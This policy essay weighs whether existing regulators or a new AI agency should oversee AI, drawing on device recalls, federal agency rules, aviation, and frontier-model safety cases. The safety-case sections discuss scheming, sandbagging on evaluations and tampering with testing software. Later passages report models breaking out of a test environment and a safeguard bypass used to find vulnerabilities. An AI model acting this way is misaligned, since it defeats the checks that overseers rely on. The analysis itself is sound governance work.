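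If missing clinical tests did cause some of the recalls, the regime failed by requiring too little evidence. Doctors can compare a neural network's diagnoses with patients' later outcomes without tracing its parameters. Recalled devices that had good clinical tests would be better evidence of whether the methods themselves fall short, but there seem to be few such devices.

Recalls are also an ambiguous measure of a regulator's performance, because each one means that a faulty product reached users and that somebody then noticed and acted. A model that misses one type of tumour may never be recalled if doctors don't notice the pattern in its errors. TechTarget's *Public companies linked to 92% of AI medical device recalls* reports a figure that might reflect weaker testing by those companies, or larger sales and more users to report faults.

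About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorization, partly because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence*, another study of device recalls, found that software changes also contributed substantially to them. Predetermined change control plans are meant to make changes after authorization safer, but so few makers use them that recall figures can't show whether they work.

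### A deadline for high-impact AI

Federal agencies have had to add some AI-specific checks. OMB's minimum practices for high-impact AI include testing before use, assessing likely effects, monitoring, training operators and giving people a way to appeal. Government Executive (2026) reported that agencies listed 445 high-impact uses in their 2025 inventories, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

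Agencies' compliance plans from autumn 2025 described very different procedures. FedScoop found that the Department of Energy had a working group with a checklist, while the Department of Transportation had an expert committee and a system that tracked every decision. Most plans explained how the agency would grant waivers from the required practices, but none reported that the agency had approved one. The plans gave almost no information about decisions agencies had already made.

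Some of the variation makes sense, because a hospital and a tax office face different risks. Langevin (2026), of the Federation of American Scientists, argues in *Who Governs Government AI?* that the procedures also vary with an agency's resources. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small body that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., was still developing its procedures. Its decisions can affect a person's liberty, so the amount of checking its AI needs shouldn't be judged by the agency's size.

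Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to adopt the required practices or stop using the AI. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not comply. Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact uses in operation and either retired four others or moved them back to development. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, neither replied nor published an updated inventory.

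Other agencies reclassified systems they had listed as high-impact, which exempted those systems from the requirements. The Department of Energy did this with two office assistants, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These changes may well have been correct, since software that drafts emails is rarely used to make important decisions. But the inventories don't give outsiders enough information to tell whether an agency was correcting a mistake or avoiding the requirements.

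AI counts as high-impact only if its output is a "principal basis" for a significant decision. If a program recommends refusing a benefit and an official signs the refusal after a short look, the agency could say that the official made the decision and the program only informed it. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a Brookings Institution researcher called the definition "extremely narrow". Agencies had presumed that 110 uses were high-impact and then decided they were not.

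NASA reported one high-impact use of AI. A spokesperson said it had the proper safeguards, but FedScoop noted that NASA's inventory listed both the monitoring procedures and the independent review as unfinished. OMB's current rules let anyone at the agency who did not help develop the system do that review. NASA has a long tradition of independent checking and had only one system to check, so a lack of suitable methods is unlikely to explain the delay.

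This evidence comes mostly from agencies' own reports. An agency can complete every field in an inventory without testing its system well, or test carefully and file late. The deadline did lead some agencies to stop or reconsider uses of AI. Nobody has published a comparison of how those systems performed before and after the new checks.

### Failures without any AI

Established reviews can also fail on conventional software. Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight-control program, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings caused it to repeatedly push down the noses of two airliners. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

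Engineers wrote MCAS, a flight-control program on the Boeing 737 MAX, by hand and could trace its code to requirements, but the requirements and the review were flawed. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would respond quickly. Boeing later gave MCAS more control over the tail, and investigators found that FAA specialists had not received full information about the change. Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf had approved much of the evidence.

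The pressure on NASA's board chairs and the late data they received are milder versions of the same problems. A regulator with sound methods and clear authority can still approve a dangerous system if its reviewers lack information or independence. After the crashes, Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers' employees and left the FAA in charge of certifying aircraft.

Most of the failures in the NASA audits and the agencies' reports are of this ordinary kind, but that doesn't show that the methods work. The auditors and reporters found missing paperwork because they were looking at paperwork. They did not test whether a competent review had missed anything in a learned system that passed it.

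There is also no comparison group. To learn whether AI-specific review works better than existing review, researchers would need to compare similar systems under both kinds and count the faults that each kind found or missed. Lugo and Davis compared AI with ordinary software, but under the same rules. The recall studies compared devices that had all gone through FDA review. OMB required all the large agencies to set up AI boards at about the same time, so there were no similar agencies without boards to compare them with.

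Even a well-designed comparison would need many systems. Suppose 6 percent of AI medical devices are recalled under the present regime, and a new regime would halve that rate. Researchers would need about 750 devices under each regime to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. The FDA had authorized only 950 by the end of the period Lee and colleagues studied.

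## Do existing reviews reach general-purpose AI models?

The FDA judged each of those 950 medical devices against its stated purpose. Aviation engineers likewise start with what a function does and how much harm its failure could cause. The developer of a large language model has no such starting point when training ends, and may say only that the model answers questions and writes code. That description covers both a student's homework and a hospital's dosing software. Engineers who don't know the use can't assess the hazards, so they can't set an assurance level or tell testers which conditions to sample.

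Much of the harm people fear from these models also involves no product that an agency certifies. A criminal might use a model to break into a bank's network. A model might pursue a goal that nobody gave it and resist correction, which researchers call loss of control. Harm can begin before release, because developers' staff use new models to write code and do research.

### One model in three settings

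Suppose a company trains and freezes a model, and an avionics manufacturer buys it to summarise airport notices for pilots. The manufacturer has to show the FAA that a mistake, such as leaving out a closed taxiway, won't create an unacceptable hazard. If pilots also receive the full notices, the function might be level D, like the Collins network that recommends a cruising altitude.

But Collins built its own network and could describe the training data to the FAA. A manufacturer that buys a language model may not know what the developer trained it on. The draft industry standard probably wouldn't help, because it covers models trained on labelled examples, and a language model learns mostly by predicting the next word of ordinary text. Even if the FAA solves these problems, it will have reviewed only the model's summaries of airport notices, with no reason to check whether the same model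 could help someone rob a bank.

A government office buys the same model to draft letters. Agencies can already buy models like this. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was offering that model on its government platform. A security official decides whether to authorize the system, and the agency's AI staff decide whether the use is high-impact. Drafting letters probably isn't, so OMB's rules for high-impact AI would not require anyone to check the letters for accuracy. If the office later asks the model which families should get housing help first, that use probably is high-impact, but the required tests will happen only if somebody notices that the use has changed.

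The company also releases the model to the public as a chatbot. The reviewers for this release are mostly the developer's own staff, who test for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards, though outsiders may join them. Before Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, Britain's AISI and private organisations helped it attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). These testers looked directly at the danger of misuse, which the FAA and the government office would have no reason to do, but Anthropic made the decision to release the model.

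No agency in any of the three settings has to approve the model itself, or what the developer's staff did with it before anyone bought it.

### A safety case for a frontier model

Some developers have tried to fill this gap with safety cases for frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published one in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two premises:

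- To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. It would also need basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows facts about itself and its circumstances and can use them.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the model can't cause severe harm by scheming. The argument is attractive because nobody has to read the model's parameters or prove that its goals are good. DeepMind supported the second premise with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

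*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined the case, each working about one day a week for three months. They first read it separately to avoid influencing one another. They then worked out for themselves how the model could cause severe harm, compared their results with DeepMind's account, and wrote "counter-cases" against the most important parts of the argument. They deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that the system is safe. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

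The reviewers found that the case lacked basic information. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The case was for "internal deployment", but they couldn't tell whether that meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android and Gmail. They also couldn't tell whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory. DeepMind had not stated an operating domain, even though it was writing about its own use of its own model.

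DeepMind based the first premise on a comparison with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm, so an AI under the same oversight would have to be as stealthy as those people to cause such harm. Barrett and colleagues replied with two accidents that caused large losses without anyone having to hide anything. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

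The CrowdStrike example is strong because a single change that passed ordinary controls did severe harm. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the loss was below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, while DeepMind's text is mostly about deliberate scheming. They are therefore stronger evidence against the headline claim that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned" than against the narrower argument supporting it.

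Many of the tests behind the second premise were alike. In nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness, the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests among the eleven. They thought only two of the five stealth tests gave the premise meaningful support.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It would then fail both sets of tests for the same reason, so the second set would add little protection. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on these tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the abilities in real use.

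Another objection is that people may not be able to oversee an AI as they oversee an employee. An AI works faster, its copies share the same faults, and it can produce more than anyone has time to read. In one DeepMind test, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35 to 56 percent of the time. If staff also use the AI to write the software that monitors it, the oversight is no longer independent of the AI.

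DeepMind had anticipated several of these objections. In its paper, it listed sandbagging as a limitation and acknowledged that companies might oversee AI less closely than they oversee people, but it still expected the case to hold in the near future. According to the reviewers, DeepMind made the headline claim deliberately broad because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The paper did not define "severe", though DeepMind researchers had written elsewhere that society should decide what counts. That is a reasonable view about acceptable risk, but a reviewer still needs a number to check the claim against.

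The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had published it as research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision, but many of the gaps matter less if it was research. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument more explicitly than most developers do, and said the shortcomings reflected the state of the field.

### Checking the developer as well as the model

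The reviewers' remaining counterargument is about what kind of evidence a safety case needs, so it applies to other developers too. Product assurance is evidence about the model, such as test results. Process assurance is evidence about how the developer builds, tests and changes the model. Organisational assurance is evidence that the people in charge are competent and can stop a release despite commercial pressure.

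Barrett and colleagues argue that product assurance alone can't justify deploying an AI system capable of severe harm, and they give four reasons:

- The developer may test one version and deploy another.
- The testing software may be faulty, or the model may have tampered with it.
- Managers may weaken oversight to save money or time.
- The staff may not be competent enough to recognise a bad test.

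Suppose a model passes every test on Monday, and on Thursday an engineer gives it permission to change the company's code. Monday's results are still accurate, but they describe the model without that permission, and running more tests that day would not have changed this. The company needs a rule that such a change requires a new assessment, and someone with the power to enforce it.

This argument is convincing, and it matches how older industries work. NASA tests its spacecraft, but it also controls changes to them and keeps its technical authorities independent of the project. Reviewers can check arrangements like these without understanding a model's parameters. However, the reviewers who examined DeepMind's case relied mainly on published documents. They showed that the case lacked evidence about DeepMind's governance, not that the governance was poor.

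A regulator would struggle to review such cases quickly enough. DeepMind limited the case to the models it tested and their immediate successors within four months, and the review took three months. Meanwhile, developers are working to improve planning and situational awareness, because those abilities make a model more useful. Barrett and colleagues note that closer contact would have let them reject the case early and ask for the missing documents, saving time.

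### Voluntary access and a forced withdrawal

Barrett and colleagues could only publish their findings, whereas a nuclear regulator can withhold permission if it finds a safety case inadequate. In June 2026, the US government took two steps that gave it more influence over frontier models, one voluntary and one compulsory.

The voluntary step was an executive order of June 2, set out in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Security agencies must develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize a mandatory licence.

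According to Lawfare, an earlier version had allowed 90 days. The order also moved the work towards the security agencies and away from the civilian standards office that had previously evaluated frontier models. Just Security called the planned test "a sturdy foundation" but criticised the administration for not making the review binding. The test is also narrow, so a model that is poor at hacking but good at evading its developer's control could fall outside the framework.

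Ten days later, on June 12, the government sent Anthropic a compulsory order by letter to cut off every foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while only a few trusted partners could use Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

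The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the basis was most likely a 2018 export control law, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips to China, but it had never issued one this broad.

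Most of what is known about the cause comes from Anthropic. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, some much weaker, and all eight could do it. The company argued that if the government recalled models for such narrow bypasses, developers could hardly release anything.

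Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and users regained access the next day. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The episode shows that the government can take a model off the market in an afternoon without creating a new agency. But it was a poor review. NASA project teams know the criteria before they reach a gate, whereas Anthropic received its order three days after release, without details of the security concern. Export controls also suit only some dangers. The order targeted foreigners, and American users lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell the two groups apart.

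There was also no agreed scale for judging how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the bypass helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argued that the voluntary scheme had become compulsory in practice, since every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. A White House official disputed this in a CNBC report, reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), saying the White House doesn't approve private companies'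 releases. Both accounts may be accurate, since no published rule requires approval, but a company that skips the review risks an order like the one Anthropic received.

The administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the framework applies to the leading closed models but exempts US companies' open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This exemption is odd from a safety point of view, because a check before release matters more for a model that nobody can recall once thousands of people have copied it than for one like Fable 5, which Anthropic could switch off.

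Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, reported in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered. Developers have also complained about the uncertainty. Axios (2026) reported in *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted a codified process instead of case-by-case decisions. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a clear and fair procedure.

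### State laws that apply to the developer

California, New York and Illinois have instead passed laws about how frontier developers manage risk. All three require large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that earlier laws rely mostly on developers' own disclosures, while Illinois adds an outside check.

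The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that large developers' duties to have a safety framework and undergo audits start a year later. From then on, an independent auditor must examine each large developer's model risks and safeguards every year. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

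The law also covers some activity before release. Developers must regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

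These laws come closer than any other government measure so far to the process and organisational assurance that Barrett and colleagues want. Davis Wright Tremaine expects them to work as a national standard, because developers won't build separate models for three large states. That could change if Congress passes a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws (Pillsbury, 2026).

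The audits may be weak, however. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but people in the field have not yet agreed on what evidence would show that a frontier model is safe. An auditor could confirm that a developer kept every commitment in its framework even if those commitments were inadequate. A developer may also release several models between annual audits, and none of the three laws requires a state official to approve a model before its release.

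### Is it enough to review each use?

People who want to rely on existing regulators can reply that harm occurs in use, so reviewing each use is enough. The airport-notice example supports them, because whether a missing taxiway is dangerous depends on what else the pilot can see, and the FAA understands that much better than a general reviewer of language models would.

Reviews of single uses can also be thorough. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which outside reviewers interview everyone from an organisation's leaders to its end users, then assess how the team built the system and how well it works. The researchers tried it on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance and a company's tool for tagging documents, and found problems specific to each system. However, they ran these trials themselves and describe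 the evidence as early.

The reply is weaker for misuse, because criminals' use of AI doesn't go through these reviews. The June executive order instructs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but prosecutors can act only after a break-in, and only if someone catches the culprit. A safeguard in the model can stop an attack before it happens, and the developer is the one who can build and test it.

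Reviewing only a model's uses also wastes effort on faults that all the uses share. Suppose 1,000 organisations each run 300 tests of the same model without a failure. By the three-divided-by-*p* rule, each can claim a failure rate below about 1 percent. If they pooled their 300,000 tests, they could claim a rate below one in 100,000. Pooling works only for faults that don't depend on the use, such as a tendency to obey instructions hidden in a document. Each organisation would still have to test for faults that depend on its own work.

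Harm during development is the hardest case for this reply. Its defenders can answer that letting a new model write the developer's own code is also a use, with particular users, permissions and safeguards, and that a reviewer could examine it much as an agency examines its office software. That would extend the review of each use to the place where frontier models first do real work. But the FAA has no reason to inspect an AI company's internal systems, and neither does a government office that buys the finished model. Illinois will get summaries of the risks, but the developer writes them.

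## Is a new AI oversight body needed?

In the United States, no federal agency is responsible for inspecting how an AI company uses a new model on its own systems. Congress could give that job to an existing agency or create a new agency to do it. The debate over which would be better is hard to follow because people use "AI oversight body" to mean organisations with very different powers.

| Type of body | What it can do | What it can't do | Example |
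|---|---|---|---|
| Board inside an agency | Set the agency's AI policy and review its waivers | Control anyone outside the agency | NASA's AI Strategy Board |
| Central technical service | Test models and lend experts to regulators | Stop a release | Britain's AISI |
| Regulator with power to refuse | Withhold or withdraw permission | Approve anything with confidence if test methods are missing | The FAA, for aircraft |

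A board helps an agency keep track of its own AI, while a technical service gives regulators skills they can't easily hire. Only a regulator adds authority over private companies. An argument against one of these bodies may therefore not apply to another. If the FAA knows aircraft better than an AI agency ever could, Congress should leave aircraft approvals with the FAA, but it could still set up a service that lends the FAA specialists in neural networks.

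### Agencies that already have the power

Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024) argued for starting with existing regulators in *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They noted that federal agencies already regulate virtually every sector where people are likely to use AI. They argued that relying on those agencies would be the most effective approach "at least in the near term", because the agencies could act without waiting for Congress and already employ people who know the industry.

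They tested the idea on commercial aviation. They listed what AI could do in two areas, air traffic control and onboard aircraft systems. Then they identified the FAA offices responsible for each and checked those offices' legal powers for gaps. They concluded that the FAA has the authority to govern AI in both areas. Corrigan and Daniels explained why in a companion essay, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI*. The law requires the FAA to set minimum safety standards for aircraft, engines, propellers and appliances, whether or not they contain AI.

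Corrigan and colleagues also found that the FAA would have to update its procedures for software assurance, testing, staff training, pilot licensing, cybersecurity and data management. They expected agencies across the government to struggle particularly with hiring people who understand AI and developing tests that measure its safety. They acknowledged that some chatbots may not fall under any agency, and said Congress may need to pass new laws for such cases.

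These are large concessions, because the FAA can have authority over an aircraft without knowing how to judge a neural network inside it. The study answers the question of authority in aviation well, but leaves open whether the methods work and whether agencies have the staff. A new agency would have the same trouble with methods, so this weakness isn't a reason to create one.

Aviation is also a favourable example, because the FAA must approve an aircraft before it carries passengers. Corrigan and Daniels expected most regulators to find that they too have the powers they need, but few have checked. A 2019 executive order called for agencies to review their authority over AI, and the Department of Health and Human Services was one of the few to respond.

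### A commission for AI

In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes that Congress create a new regulator. The commission would have five members and the power to investigate AI companies, require regular reports from them, make rules and impose fines. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Companies could challenge its rules and fines in court, and probably its emergency orders too. Congress might require the commission to report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of its creation.

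Sunstein calls his proposals tentative and leaves open whether the commission should license AI. Without licensing, the commission could order a dangerous model off the market, but developers would not need its permission to release a model. Its power would be closer to a product recall than to a NASA review gate.

A commission with emergency powers would have been better equipped to handle the Fable 5 episode than the Commerce Department, which apparently had to rely on export controls. The commission could have ordered Anthropic to fix the specific weakness for every user, and a judge could have reviewed the order. The commission might still have misjudged how serious the weakness was.

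*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) also uses the export control order as an example. It borrows the idea of technical debt from programmers, who often take shortcuts to finish software on time. Each shortcut makes the next change harder, until the team has to stop and rebuild. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that governments build up "regulatory debt" in a similar way when they rely on laws written for other purposes and industries. They want Congress to create an expert agency whose rules would cover safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection.

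The argument is strong against using export controls to review a model's safeguards, but weaker against having the FAA review a neural network in a cockpit, because aircraft safety law already covers it.

For decades, American courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. Corrigan and Daniels thought this made existing powers more attractive, because agencies that used them would not spend limited resources on new procedures that courts might overturn. That makes sense when the existing law clearly covers AI. But if an agency has to apply a law about something else to AI, a new law would be safer, because judges can now reject the agency's interpretation more easily.

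Ramzanali and Lenhart also propose a very broad agency. They reason that AI companies depend on the markets for data, cloud computing, search engines and app stores, which Congress has never properly regulated. That may be true, but an agency responsible for all of them would have many priorities besides the safety of frontier models, and Congress would have more to argue about before creating it.

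A regulator that can refuse permission needs grounds for refusing. Suppose a licensing commission had received DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It could have sent the case back because DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". DeepMind would then have asked what evidence would be enough, and researchers don't yet agree on that. Withholding approval in the meantime, as aviation regulators do, would amount to pausing the release of frontier models. Some people want a pause, but imposing one is a much bigger decision than setting up a commission.

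### Standards and auditors instead of an agency

Other proposals would leave most of the checking to bodies outside government. In July 2026, the Trump administration considered an AI watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). FINRA is a private, industry-funded body that oversees American brokers and is supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan, under which the AI watchdog would also report to the SEC.

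The plan resembled one that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had published a few days earlier. He suggested that a board of independent technical experts review models and work with government laboratories on tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. AI companies would pay for the staff and computing power. It was unclear what tests the administration had in mind, who would pay for them or how much the SEC would do.

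Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces laws that Congress passed and the SEC approves its work. They also cite Better Markets, a campaign group that found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that support. An AI version would have neither an established body of law nor a regulator with experience of AI. Congress could supply the law, but it would then have done much of the work of creating an agency.

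Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, prefers an independent standard-setter to an agency. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that AI companies have already built much of what a regulator would demand. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses, for example, has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once stopped the company from putting real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But no independent party checks that such reviews took place. Gadinis wants a written standard for frontier laboratories, and auditors who verify that each laboratory has met it.

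His model is international accounting. Accountants' professional bodies set up a committee in 1973 to write common standards, and for about 25 years it operated much like a club. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the standard-setters became independent of the industry. Members worked full time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use their standards.

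This history supports Gadinis's claim that a private body can write rules that governments trust. It also shows how much such a body needs a regulator, because the committee reformed only after the SEC pressured it. Accounting is also easier to check than AI. An auditor can compare a company's stated cash with its bank balance, but has no comparable record for checking a claim that a model won't help someone build a weapon.

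The administration has so far settled for a voluntary arrangement. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to the dates listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

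- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors will arrive a month before the standards are due, and they have no deadline. Each company sets its own internal standards. If a company's standard only requires it to "test each model for hacking ability", an auditor may have to pass it for running one easy test. A common standard like the one Gadinis wants would make these audits more useful. The accord still has some value because an auditor inside the company may see things that no outsider sees now, but the company can end the arrangement at any time.

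### How the European Union divides the work

The European Union has an AI-specific regulator but also gives existing regulators a large role. It passed the AI Act because, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, existing legislation gives some protection but not enough for the particular problems of AI. The Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the latest division of responsibility among these regulators from August 2, 2026, after amendments that the EU adopted in July.

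Suppose a company develops a general-purpose language model that people use in several places. In the last three rows of this table, the model does a job that affects safety.

| Where the model is | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| On its own | The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission |
| In the developer's own chatbot | The AI Office |
| In another company's tool for sorting job applications | A national authority |
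| In a medical device | The bodies that already assess devices, which must also check the AI requirements |
| In a factory robot | Machinery authorities, under AI requirements that the Commission must add to machinery law |
| In an aircraft | Aviation authorities, whose new rules must take the AI requirements into account |

The amendments, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave the AI Office more to supervise but returned machinery to its own regulators. The Office already had sole responsibility for an AI system when one company developed both the system and the model inside it. It now also has sole responsibility when two companies in the same group developed them, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machines, and the Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent requirements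 into machinery law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a legal guide, describes the protection as "relocated" rather than dropped.

The EU's AI Office can be a fairly tough regulator. Since August 2 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). These requirements cover much of what American regulators have no reason to examine. But developers don't need the office's approval before releasing a model, so the office can refuse a model only by ordering its withdrawal.

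Its capacity is much smaller than its powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July. That month, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

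The EU has had trouble with methods too. It amended its AI Act to postpone the rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says they mainly bought time.

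### Who should employ the experts?

Corrigan and colleagues argue that it is easier to teach industry experts about AI than to teach AI experts about every industry. Their argument is convincing when the danger depends on the industry. An FAA engineer already knows why a closed taxiway matters and could learn how a language model summarises text. But an AI specialist would need years to learn how pilots use airport notices, and would then have to learn how hospitals work from scratch.

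The argument is weaker for faults that affect every use of a model, such as obeying instructions hidden in a document. If 20 agencies investigate these faults separately, most will do it badly because there are few specialists to hire.

Agencies could need fewer AI specialists if they shared them. Suppose 20 agencies each receive three AI applications a year, and each application takes a specialist two months to assess. If every agency hires its own specialist, each specialist will be busy for only half the year and see only three cases. A central team of ten could handle all 60 applications, and its members could learn from one another's cases. They would still need someone from each agency to explain how people use the products it reviews, so the team would assist the agencies' reviewers, not replace them.

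The EU uses a version of this arrangement. Product assessors continue their work, and the AI Office employs specialists in general-purpose models. The assessors also have to show that they can assess AI. Those that already check products such as medical devices may check the AI requirements for now, but must apply for a separate AI designation by January 28, 2028. This requirement is a sensible answer to the worry that industry experts won't learn enough about AI, provided the authorities are willing to reject some applicants.

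Neither a central team nor a new agency would create more specialists. AI companies compete for the same people and can usually pay more, which is one reason Hassabis wants the industry to fund its own watchdog.

### Overlaps and gaps

A new regulator for all AI would duplicate a lot of work. A company that made a factory robot would have to satisfy both the machinery regulator and the AI regulator, and the two might require different tests of the same brake. The EU changed its law partly to address this problem. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), which announces its vote on the amendments, lists an end to overlapping rules for machinery among the main changes.

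People who favour a new body can reply that two reviews may catch more problems than one. That is true if the reviewers look for different things, as when a machinery expert tests the brake and an AI expert checks the training data. The EU's solution combines both checks in a single assessment, so the company prepares one set of evidence. For machinery, this solution also depends on the Commission writing AI requirements into machinery law by EU lawmakers' August 2028 deadline.

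The objection that a new regulator would duplicate the work of existing agencies is much weaker if the regulator covers only frontier models, because no federal law clearly makes any agency responsible for them. Corrigan and colleagues accept that their approach leaves room for new powers over general-purpose AI, so the two sides are closer on this point than their papers' titles suggest.

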